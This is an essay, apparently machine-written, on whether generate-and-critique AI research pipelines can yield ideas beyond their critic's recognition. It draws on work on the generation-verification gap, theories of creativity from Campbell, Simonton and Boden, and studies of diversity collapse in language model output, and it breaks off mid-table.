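# Can generate-and-critique AI research pipelines produce ideas their critic cannot already recognize?

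## How the pipeline works and what the question means

A generate-and-critique pipeline uses AI models to search for ideas. One model, the generator, writes many candidate ideas. Another, the critic, reads their descriptions and picks the few that look worth pursuing. Many plans for automating research work this way, including plans for automating work on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Since every idea has to get past the critic, the question is whether such a pipeline can find anything new, or only more of what its critic already rates well.

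### Generator and critic

The generator is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling procedure uses those probabilities to pick one at random and add it to the text, and the process repeats. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a greater chance. A user who wants a thousand ideas can run the same prompt a thousand times, but some of the ideas may repeat, whatever the temperature.

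The simplest critic is a language model, either the one that generated the ideas or a different one, prompted to score them. Its standards come from its training and from the prompt, which often includes a rubric listing what counts as good.

Developers can also train a critic, usually called a reward model. They start with pairs of texts in which somebody has marked the better one, and train a network to give each text a numerical score. Under the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a judge prefers text A to text B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training raises the predicted probability of the judges' actual choices, so the preferred texts tend to score higher. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the resulting score estimates how close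 a text comes to the preferred texts in the training comparisons. Treating the score as a measure of quality assumes that this similarity still tracks quality for new kinds of text.

A pipeline can use the critic's scores as a filter, keeping the top candidates and leaving the generator unchanged. It can also use them to train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once the generator has been trained on the critic's scores, the critic's standards shape which ideas it proposes as well as which ones the pipeline keeps.

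### The day-dreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern tried to explain why language models, for all their knowledge, had not yet made a breakthrough. That has since changed, but the pipeline he proposed is still a good example because it is simple enough to follow from end to end. People often have ideas while thinking about nothing in particular. Gwern guesses that the idle brain keeps pairing stored facts and brings a pair to consciousness when the combination is interesting. A language model does nothing between prompts, so his "day-dreaming loop" would have it use that time to look for interesting combinations too.

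A program draws two passages at random from a database and puts them into a prompt. The prompt instructs the generator to find a deep and non-obvious connection, such as a hypothesis, an analogy or a research question. It suggests considering whether one concept could serve as a metaphor for the other, whether the two pose a similar problem in different fields, and whether there is a revealing contradiction between them. The program then sends the result to a critic with a separate prompt. The critic scores it from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness and gives a brief justification. On the novelty scale, 1 means obvious and 10 means "paradigm-shifting". Usefulness covers whether the idea could lead to a testable hypothesis, a product or a solution to a problem. Ideas that score well go into the database, where the program can later draw them as half of a new pair.

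That last step keeps giving the program new pairs to try. A thousand stored passages make 499,500 pairs, and adding one idea makes another thousand. The program also doesn't need to try combinations of three, since it can store a link between two passages and pair that link with a third. Nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, however. Gwern's rough upper bound is that day-dreaming might multiply the cost of running a model by twenty. He doubts that anyone can save much by drawing only related passages, since the far-fetched pairs may be the valuable ones.

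The critic's scores determine both which ideas the pipeline outputs and which ones it builds on, because a rejected idea never enters the database or seeds another. Gwern, who saw some of the danger, called the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wondered whether results should go to an outside reviewer before the program saves them.

Sean Goedecke's blog post on getting brand new ideas out of language models discusses the loop as an example of scaffolding, the ordinary program around a model that feeds it data and acts on what it writes. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a related design in which a "dream" module produces rambling text, an independent judge running at temperature zero extracts the novel idea, and another module writes it up properly.

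In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested the components of a similar architecture in a controlled experiment with 24 conditions. The system wrote open-ended story text, and a separate AI judge scored how surprising and connected it was, so the results bear on research ideas only indirectly. Most of the benefit came from simply inserting a sentence on a new subject every few hundred tokens. The judge inside the loop and the memory carried across interruptions added nothing. When the program rotated through the same four interrupting sentences, the model often copied its own earlier passages. The separate judge scored these copies as surprising and well connected because it could see only the most recent 600 tokens. A critic that scores novelty can only compare an idea with what it has seen or remembers.

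### Whether judging is the easy part

In arguing for the loop, Gwern assumes that judging is easier than generating, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and more ambitious plans than his also depend on it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his main reasons for optimism. He argued that if AI systems can produce alignment research and people need only assess it, the work should go much faster.

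There is good evidence that the gap exists. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small language models wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs, and chose a favourite. A stronger model then compared the favourites with stories written in a single attempt. The favourites won more than half the time even when there were only two stories to choose from, and their advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model that wrote them. However, the stronger model's preferences were the measure of quality, so part of the gain could reflect a taste that the two models share.

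It is less clear how far this carries over to research. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three gaps that often go under one name: a factual gap (recognizing a name is easier than recalling it), a computational gap (checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it) and an aesthetic gap (readers who could never write like Shakespeare can see that he is good). Objective measurement works for facts and puzzles but mostly fails for aesthetic judgement. An untried research proposal seems closer to the aesthetic case than to the puzzle, because there is no answer key to check it against.

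For some tasks, generating a solution is easier than verifying one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to draw. Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many scientific hypotheses are like this. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. Leike also listed exceptions, and he left open how much easier evaluation remains than generation without real-world feedback, such as when a reviewer has to judge code without running it. A critic that scores ideas before anyone tries them also lacks this feedback.

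The opposing view is that judgement is the bottleneck. A model can quickly generate thousands of proposals for a hard problem, and a few of them are probably good, but somebody has to find those few. Judgement can be the bottleneck even if judging a proposal is easier than generating one, because taking more samples makes up for a weak generator but gives a weak critic more chances to be wrong. Leike, by then at Anthropic, conceded in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that automated alignment research might get stuck on research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in, because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably.

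### Four meanings of "cannot recognize"

To recognize an idea, in the sense that matters for a pipeline, is to rate a good idea above its rivals on reading it. When people ask whether a pipeline can find ideas its critic cannot already recognize, they may have any of four things in mind:

1. The critic could not have produced the idea.
2. The idea lies outside the examples from which the critic learned its standards.
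3. The critic rejects the idea on first reading but would accept it after hearing an argument or seeing evidence.
4. The critic rejects the idea whatever anyone says for it, and only an outcome test, meaning an actual trial such as an experiment or a proof check, shows its worth.

A critic can in principle recognize ideas it could not have produced. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to judge routes through a network of points. A correct route, known as a Hamiltonian cycle, visits every point once and returns to the start. On networks that were not in its training data, the model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time. When the same model generated routes itself, none were correct. Each route's score compared the probability the model assigned to it after training with the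 probability before training, so the same model served as both judge and writer. Razin and colleagues also proved why this can happen. Training only needs to make correct routes somewhat more likely than they were, and a route that was extremely unlikely at first can become much more likely and still never appear in a sample.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar order with invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Models could confirm a fact earlier in training than they could supply it. *UQ* (2025), a study of language models on unsolved questions, reports that in preliminary tests on harder questions with known answers, stronger models improved faster at judging other models' answers than at answering.

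Those routes and facts were still of the kind the models had trained on. Ideas unlike the critic's training examples raise a separate problem, and the same work by Razin and colleagues shows that a text can be unfamiliar in more than one way. They trained two types of reward model on identical comparisons of chatbot answers. One type scores a text from the network's internal representation of it, and the other from the probabilities of its particular tokens. The type that used internal representations held up better when answers were reworded or translated. The type that used token probabilities did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both. So a critic may handle one kind of unfamiliarity but not another. For research ideas, a known method in strange vocabulary and a new kind of method in ordinary vocabulary may well be different tests.

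When a critic would accept a good idea only after seeing an argument for it, the procedure may be more at fault than the critic. A pipeline that scores each idea only once will lose such ideas, though adding the argument to a language model's prompt and scoring the idea again takes little extra computation. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws in a text when a model supplied critiques, which suggests that such help can change verdicts. But finding flaws leads reviewers to reject work they would have accepted, while rescuing a good idea requires persuading the critic to accept something it rejected. A system that can do this may also be able to persuade the critic to accept bad ideas.

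The remaining ideas can't be defended by argument, so a result has to override the critic's opinion. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Measuring the outer hexagon shows whether an arrangement beats the previous best, even if it looks hopeless to every expert.

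### What a filter can pass

Part of the question in the title is a matter of logic and needs no experiment. A pipeline that only filters its generator's ideas returns only those its critic accepts, however inventive the generator is. If "cannot recognize" means "would reject, whatever anyone says", such a pipeline can never return an idea its critic cannot recognize.

Logic alone does not determine how many ideas a critic would approve. A critic assigns a score to any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. The ideas it would approve may extend far beyond its training examples or hardly at all, so the range has to be measured.

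Unlike the ideal filter, many practical filters rank candidates and keep the top few, so a good idea can fail because the critic scored several others higher, and a bad one can pass because the rest of the batch was worse. A critic may also pass a good idea because its description is fluent, so passing does not prove that the critic recognized the idea's value.

The rest depends on whether another part of the pipeline can overrule the critic. A second round can let the generator answer objections, and a designer can set aside part of the budget for candidates that scored badly. Leike suggests going further by letting models try many things that a researcher with good taste would dismiss, then filtering the findings, so that ideas are judged once there are results. For some alignment failures, such as deception, researchers at Anthropic can use public benchmarks to decide whether a method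 worked. How much of this a project can do depends on how long a trial takes, which ranges from a moment of computation for the hexagons to years for the diet.

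## Creativity as variation and selection

The problem of recognizing something new is much older than language models. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates proposes to search for a definition of virtue, although he says he doesn't know what virtue is. Meno objects that even if Socrates came across the right answer, he wouldn't know it was right. Socrates restates this objection as a dilemma, which Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*: nobody needs to search for what he knows, and nobody can search for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for. Plato's answer was that the soul learned everything before birth, so searching is remembering.

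A more modern reply is that people can know what a thing has to do without knowing what the thing is. Someone who has forgotten the combination to a safe will recognize it when the door opens. This reply works well when a pipeline has an outcome test, which serves the same purpose as the door opening. It works less well at the start of research, when a scientist has to pick a problem before anyone knows what a solution would look like.

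### Polanyi and tacit knowledge

That early choice interested Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension*, reproduced on the web page *more Meno*, he wrote that to see a problem is to see something hidden. The researcher senses that some scattered facts fit together before being able to say how. The problem is good if this sense is right, and original if nobody else has it.

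Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In a 1962 article, he explained why people can't put it into words. A reader relies on the letters of a word while attending to its meaning, and loses the meaning by staring at the letters. Polanyi thought people similarly rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and can't list the particulars without losing sight of the whole. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) concluded that, in science, no rules account for how a researcher finds a good idea, and there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution.

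If Polanyi was right, a rubric can contain only the part of a good researcher's judgement that the researcher can state. A critic trained on researchers' choices might learn some of the rest, since training can reproduce unwritten standards. But Polanyi did more to name this ability than to explain it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* objects that his version of the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. A sense that facts fit together can also be mistaken, and only later work shows whether it was.

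### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell made the case for blind trials in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), and reprinted the core of his argument in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997). He argued that knowledge about the world grew enormously between a virus-like ancestor and the modern physicist, without any outside source supplying it. Steps that only applied existing knowledge were not real gains. The real gains went beyond the limits of foresight, and Campbell called them blind in that sense. The explorations that succeeded began as blind as the ones that failed, and succeeded because of the environment they met.

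The process needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve and copy those selected. Campbell claimed that this process underlies every genuine increase in knowledge.

Campbell set two requirements for calling variations "blind," which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2013) quotes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. The variations must be independent of the conditions in which they occur. A correct trial must also be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial. Variations can meet both requirements without being random. A thief who tries a bicycle lock at 000, then 001, and so on up to 999 is systematic but still blind, because the order of the trials is unrelated to the right number.

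Campbell acknowledged that people rarely search like the thief. He explained the difference with vicarious selectors, which are internal tests that stand in for trials in the world. An animal could find out whether a food is nourishing by living on it for a month, but a sweet taste gives a rough indication at once. Natural selection produced that taste by removing animals with less reliable ones. Similarly, sight lets an animal detect a wall without walking into it, and thought lets a person test a plan without carrying it out. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, describes these selectors as a nested hierarchy in which knowledge that survived earlier trials screens new ones before the environment does. That knowledge can itself vary and undergo selection at a level further out.

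Campbell argued that each shortcut contains wisdom about the environment originally gained through blind variation and selective retention, and that each still involves some blind variation. A chemist who dismisses a hundred compounds at a glance is using the results of earlier chemists' trials. In 1960 Campbell also counted a well-adapted body as a kind of knowledge, but by the last paper he used the word only for the vicarious processes.

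A shortcut can be wrong, as when saccharin tastes sweet but has no food value. Campbell's last paper adds a more general reason for error, that the world is never the only thing shaping a belief. In his example, a mosaic of a street scene depends partly on the street, but also on the size of the stones, the colours available and the cement. He thought the same was true of nerve cells, language and scientific communities, whose need to hold together biases their picture of the world. He had also noticed that variation, selection and reproduction described his relatives' Appalachian churches just as well as they described science. Selection fits beliefs to whatever does the selecting, which may not be the truth.

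An AI critic is a vicarious selector in Campbell's sense, meaning that its judgment substitutes for trying the idea. Its standards come from texts and verdicts that people produced partly in response to real results and partly for other reasons, such as fashion or admiration for good prose.

### Simonton's formulas

Campbell never defined a creative idea. Simonton thought this was why the argument over Campbell's theory had gone on for fifty years, and he tried to settle it by defining a creative idea with three numbers, each between 0 and 1.

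A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier shows what they mean. Two cords hung from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and participants had to tie them together using objects in the room. For each possible solution, p is the probability that a person thinks of it at the start, u is its utility, or how well it works, and v is how much the person knows about that utility before producing and testing the idea. Lengthening one cord with an extension cord has a high p and a high v. Tying pliers to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum works just as well, but few people thought of it, and most of those who did needed a hint. Practice with ordinary pendulums made no difference.

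Simonton defines an idea's creativity c and its sightedness s as follows:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

Creativity is the product of originality, utility and surprise. An idea's blindness is 1 − s, where s is its sightedness, and the sightedness of a set of ideas is the average over its members. In his later paper *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton works through the example of a hunch, with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5. The table compares the hunch with three other equally useful ideas.

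| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.648 |
| Hunch (Simonton's case) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Long shot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.576 | 0.016 |
| Unlikely idea of known value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

The last idea scores zero because 1 − v is zero, whatever the other two numbers are. The score includes this factor because someone who already knows an idea will work learns nothing by trying it. Simonton's example is the quadratic formula, which gives a mathematician the right roots every time. The mathematician doesn't need trial and error, and checking the roots is only quality control.

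High sightedness rules out high creativity. The two formulas imply that c is at most (1 − √s)² for an idea of full utility, so an idea with a sightedness of 0.64 can't score above 0.04. Low sightedness doesn't guarantee high creativity, though, because most blind ideas are useless. Simonton therefore expects creativity scores to cluster at zero with a long thin tail, and concludes that a scientist who wants more creative ideas has to risk proportionately more uncreative ones.

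If a person is certain that an idea is excellent but would never propose it, then v is 1 and p is 0, so the sightedness formula gives an s of 0. Simonton defines an s of 0 as total blindness, but in his list of types he classifies this case as "irrational suppression", separate from the blind types. A low s can therefore reflect reluctance to propose an idea as well as ignorance of its value.

Both p and v describe the state of a mind before an idea appears, while a pipeline's critic reads the idea afterwards. Simonton allows the idea to be tested either directly, as in a laboratory experiment, or by a thought experiment run against an internal picture of the world. A critic's reading is the second kind of test. An idea can therefore score close to 1 for creativity and still be one that the critic recognizes immediately, because recognizing a good idea doesn't require having known about it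 in advance. The difference between recognition and prior knowledge shrinks if the generator's chance of proposing an idea already depends on how the critic would judge it.

Simonton's index also depends on how surprising an idea was to its inventor, which may not matter for a research project. Two inventors independently arrived at the Pelton water wheel, one by adapting an earlier device and the other after a lucky accident. The wheels were identical, but the formula rates the second inventor's idea as more creative because it surprised its inventor more. A critic reading descriptions of the two wheels could not tell them apart, and either would have suited anyone who needed a water wheel.

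### Boden and Wiggins on rules and value

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or an analogy does. Gwern's day-dreaming loop, which pairs stored passages at random, is a direct attempt at this. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thought such as chess or tonal music, and finds things that the rules allow but nobody has reached. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden's examples include Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the home key in music, and August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring at a time when chemists were used to thinking of open chains.

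Transformation is the hardest kind for a critic to judge, because the standards of judgement often belong to the conceptual space being transformed. A listener who judges a piece by how well it returns to its home key will hear Schoenberg's atonal works as failures. Simonton doubts that the three kinds are so different. He cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who analysed 100 discoveries and 100 inventions and could break down every one into a combination. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a critic tell which combinations break a rule, or whether the rule was worth keeping.

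In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's account in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He starts with a universe of all possible concepts, including those that nobody would accept. A set of rules, R, determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space. A strategy, T, determines how the creator gets from one concept to the next. An evaluation function, E, gives each concept a value. For poetry, R might determine whether something is a sonnet and E whether it is any good.

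Because R and T are separate, the strategy can produce concepts that break the rules. Wiggins called this aberration, and distinguished its cases by how many of those concepts E rates as valuable. Suppose a poet's habits produce ten poems of fifteen lines, one too many for a sonnet. If E rates all ten as valuable, the aberration is perfect, and the poet has good reason to widen R. If it rates three as valuable, the aberration is productive, and the poet might change R to allow poems like those three and change T to produce fewer like the other seven. If it rates none as valuable, the aberration is pointless, and only T needs changing. Wiggins described transformational creativity as exploration one level up, a search through possible rules instead of possible poems. His framework also covers uninspiration, in which the space contains nothing of value or the strategy never reaches the valuable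 part.

So an idea can break the rules of its field and still do well by an unchanged standard of value. In a pipeline, this depends on the critic keeping R and E separate. If a rubric scores proposals on how closely they resemble good work in the field, the rules become part of the evaluation and no aberration can score well, but one can if the rubric scores whether the proposal would achieve its goal. It is hard to know which of these a trained reward model measures, because it gives a single number and the good ideas in most of its training examples probably followed the rules too.

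### The dispute over blindness

Many psychologists and philosophers reject Campbell's account, and Simonton concedes that its opponents may outnumber its supporters. Their most common objection is that experts don't search blindly. A good chess player considers a handful of moves, most of them sensible.

Campbell met this objection early, in the case of the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that Herbert Simon helped write, which proved theorems in logic using rules of thumb to avoid trying everything. Campbell replied, in a passage that *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes, that where such selectivity is right, it represents "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and so doesn't explain what is innovative in the solution. Where it is wrong, it keeps the search away from places where a solution might be. Where it is partly right, as he thought Simon's rules were, it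 excludes some unusual solutions.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003) turned this into a general argument in *Variations in Variation and Selection*. If a process meets a requirement without selection, it does so either by luck or because something guided it beforehand. That guidance was itself either lucky or the product of earlier selection. Luck might explain one success but hardly regular success, so selection must play a role at some point.

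This is a good explanation of where guidance comes from, but a weaker reply to the critics, who were talking about the moment of discovery. A physicist's training may come from many past trials, but the physicist's next hypothesis still isn't blind in the way the thief's next number is. Anyone building a pipeline also needs to know how much guidance the generator has now, wherever it came from.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner made the objection more precise with a definition from biology. A mutation is directed if it is more likely than the alternative because it is fitter. Undirectedness is the absence of any such influence, so on her view it has no degrees, and a hypothesis that owes anything to the scientist's knowledge of what works isn't blind. Simonton replied that even literal blindness has degrees, so on his view an expert's hunch can be partly blind. He also said the theory never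 depended on the comparison with biology. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a version of it in 1855, four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

Allowing degrees makes the theory easier to defend but less informative. In Simonton's formulas, v raises sightedness and lowers creativity, so the two conflict by definition. He anticipates this complaint and removes v from both, leaving c = (1 − p) × u for creativity and s = p × u for sightedness. These still conflict, because p raises s and lowers c. He adds that the formulas predict a distinctive scatter, with creativity varying widely among blind ideas and staying low among sighted ones, but this also follows from the definitions. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* (1995) addresses the same charge against Campbell. Its chapter *Universal Selection Theory* quotes the reply that knowledge could conceivably have grown in some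 other way, such as through prayer. This reply defends Campbell's claim, which was about how knowledge actually grew, but not Simonton's formulas.

Observation can settle how much scientists know before they try something. Simonton reports that about a quarter of the discoveries in Thagard's sample depended significantly on chance. That is too many for a theory in which experts simply know what to try, but prior knowledge could still have guided the rest.

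The psychologist Liane Gabora objects to the selection half of the theory. She argues that selection needs separate variants that exist side by side, whereas a person thinking about a problem has a half-formed idea. Considering it changes both the idea and what the person looks for next. Bickhard and Campbell's general reply to objections of this type is that selection is a form of explanation in its own right, so thought doesn't have to match the details of biology. One of their examples is a growing crystal. Molecules drift about in a solution, and those that happen to meet the crystal's surface in the right position stay there, so selection occurs without a set of finished crystals to choose from.

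The example shows that selection can work piece by piece, but each molecule is definite in a way that a half-formed idea may not be. Simonton's p, u and v also apply only to definite ideas. A generate-and-critique pipeline avoids this difficulty because its generator writes each proposal as a separate text. Gabora's point then applies to what a simple filter leaves out, which is the slow reworking a person would have given a weak idea.

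### A fixed critic and a revisable one

On Campbell's account, a critic whose standards never change can still pass ideas that are new to everyone, if they are good for reasons its standards already cover. But it will keep missing the same kinds of unusual solutions, however many candidates the generator writes. Revising the critic helps if the revision uses results from further out in the hierarchy, and those results must include some for ideas the critic rejected.

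Simonton says that when an idea passes a thought experiment but does worse than expected in a direct test, the scientist has to revise the internal picture that approved it. But an idea the critic underrated never reaches the direct test, so the error goes uncorrected unless an accident exposes it. Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and was killing the bacteria around it. He would never have planned that experiment, and Simonton thinks most bacteriologists of the time would simply have sterilized the dish. To correct this kind of error without relying on accidents, a pipeline would need to deliberately test some of the ideas its critic rejects.

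In Polanyi's view, researchers' sense of what is promising improves as they get further into a problem, in ways they can't fully state. A critic with a fixed written rubric should therefore fall behind them, and rewriting the rubric should only partly close the gap. Retraining the critic on the researchers' latest choices should work better, as long as their own sense of the problem is sound.

A fixed critic may be enough for Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds of creativity. For the transformational kind, it depends on whether the standard of value stays the same when the rules change. Kekulé's ring broke a habit of thought, but chemists could judge it as they judged other structures, by whether it accounted for the behaviour of benzene. E, Wiggins's set of rules for evaluating ideas, could therefore stay the same. Schoenberg needed listeners who valued different things, so E had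 to change, and nothing in Wiggins's framework determines whether a new E is better than the old one. Campbell would have looked for a more external test to decide. Without one, a revised critic may have different standards but not better ones.

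## What a language model generator can supply

A critic can only judge ideas that the generator proposes. Suppose that, on a given prompt, a generator has a one-in-a-million chance per sample of proposing a particular good idea, counting every way of wording it. The chance that the idea appears at least once in 1,000 independent samples is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of batches, even a perfect critic can't select it. A 50% chance of seeing the idea would take about 693,000 samples, and a 95% chance about 3 million.

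Changing the prompt can help far more than drawing more samples. If a different prompt raises the chance of generating the idea to one in a thousand per sample, a batch of 1,000 samples will contain it 63% of the time. The ideas that reach the critic therefore depend heavily on how the generator spreads its probability over ideas, and language models tend to concentrate it on a few.

### Why samples cluster

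Part of the cause is the training text. A model that learns to predict text gives a high probability to whatever usually comes next, so a common idea starts with an advantage over a rare one of equal merit. A few thousand documents can be enough to establish a pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno examined the recurrence of the name Elias and a lighthouse in machine-written fiction, and in one open model traced it to 3,053 stories in the later training data.

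That later training, called post-training, turns a text predictor (the base model) into an assistant and usually narrows its output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published copies from each stage of training. On 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and estimated how many effectively different answers the 16 contained. The average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished assistants. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a judge model preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. This tradeoff is good for a user who wants one story but worse for a pipeline that needs a thousand different proposals.

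When the model lost diversity depended on its training data. One version lost 62% of the base model's diversity while learning to imitate two other models. Another, which also learned from a wider range of sources, lost only 38% at that stage and a further 23% during training on preferences. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was useful. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

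Preference training narrows a model's output partly because of the people who supply the preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar or probable text regardless of its quality. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

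The same work derives the consequences. Suppose the reward for an answer equals its true quality plus α times the logarithm of p, the base model's probability for that answer. Standard preference training also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight of β. At the optimum, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

p^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

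Among answers of equal quality, only p^γ varies. If α equals β, γ is 2, and an idea that was 100 times less likely than its rival becomes 10,000 times less likely. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, since the bias is in the ratings it learns to predict.

Reusing one prompt many times makes the problem worse because each sample is independent. The generator has no record of its earlier proposals, so it can't avoid repeating them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution the task called for.

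### How much models repeat themselves

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each query from each model. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This similarity approaches 1 as the texts become more alike. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

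For comparison, Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same query will look alike even when their ideas differ. Using data from the original study, they paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Ordinary same-query pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

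Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Rarer answers included a glacier and a calligrapher, mostly in responses that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The models could produce unusual ideas but seldom gave them first. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, though. Neither study measured human answers, so neither can show that models give less varied answers than people.

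Other studies did compare the diversity of model and human answers. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct answers among ten from each model, treating two as distinct only if a user would benefit from seeing both. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while eight researchers from a single institution gave more varied answers than most of the models. Larger models were often more repetitive. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.74 distinct answers and the largest 3.20. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than human ideas in every one, by margins from small to very large.

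Those models are all old now, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer ones and still found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they should match.

Drawing more samples brings diminishing returns. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models solved 20 mathematics problems using 144 distinct strategies. A second run raised the total to 167 and a third to 177. Across a larger set of 80 problems, the models found 50 valid strategies that were missing from a reference collection of human solutions, so they can supply ideas from outside a known list. But the two extra runs on the 20 problems added only two such strategies, and most of what they added was already in the collection.

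### Sampling "alien" research directions

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) searched directly for ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to propose. They started with 16,068 papers about language models. A language model summarized each paper's methods and extracted short statements, each describing a technique and its purpose. A clustering program then grouped the 82,255 statements by meaning into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains between three and four atoms, so the search treats any set of three as a candidate idea.

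Two small networks score the candidates. The first learned to predict the next atom in a paper from the ones before it. Its coherence score is the average log-probability of the atoms in a set, which is high when they look like they belong in the same paper.

The second estimates cognitive availability, meaning how well placed existing researchers are to think of a combination. Artiles and colleagues split each author's atoms into two groups and trained the network to match groups from the same author. The network can then compare a new combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. The availability score is the median of the ten closest matches, so a single prolific generalist can't make a combination look available.

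The final ranking uses the formula

F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores in standard deviations from the average. This β is unrelated to the one in preference training, and the team set it to 0.7. A set that is one standard deviation above average in coherence and two in unavailability scores 1.7. A set that is three above average in coherence but only average in unavailability scores 0.9. The program ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets and kept the top 300, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote each one up as a short proposal.

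For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose sets from the same list of atoms, either in 300 separate calls or all in one batch. In the table, a near-duplicate is an idea that shares at least two atoms with another idea in the same portfolio.

| Source of 300 ideas | Effectively distinct ideas | Near-duplicates | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate calls | 56.5 | 96.3% | 4.03 |
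| Claude, one batch | 197.9 | 81.7% | not rated |
| Gemini, separate calls | 97.4 | 94.0% | 3.68 |
| Gemini, one batch | 182.7 | 94.0% | not rated |
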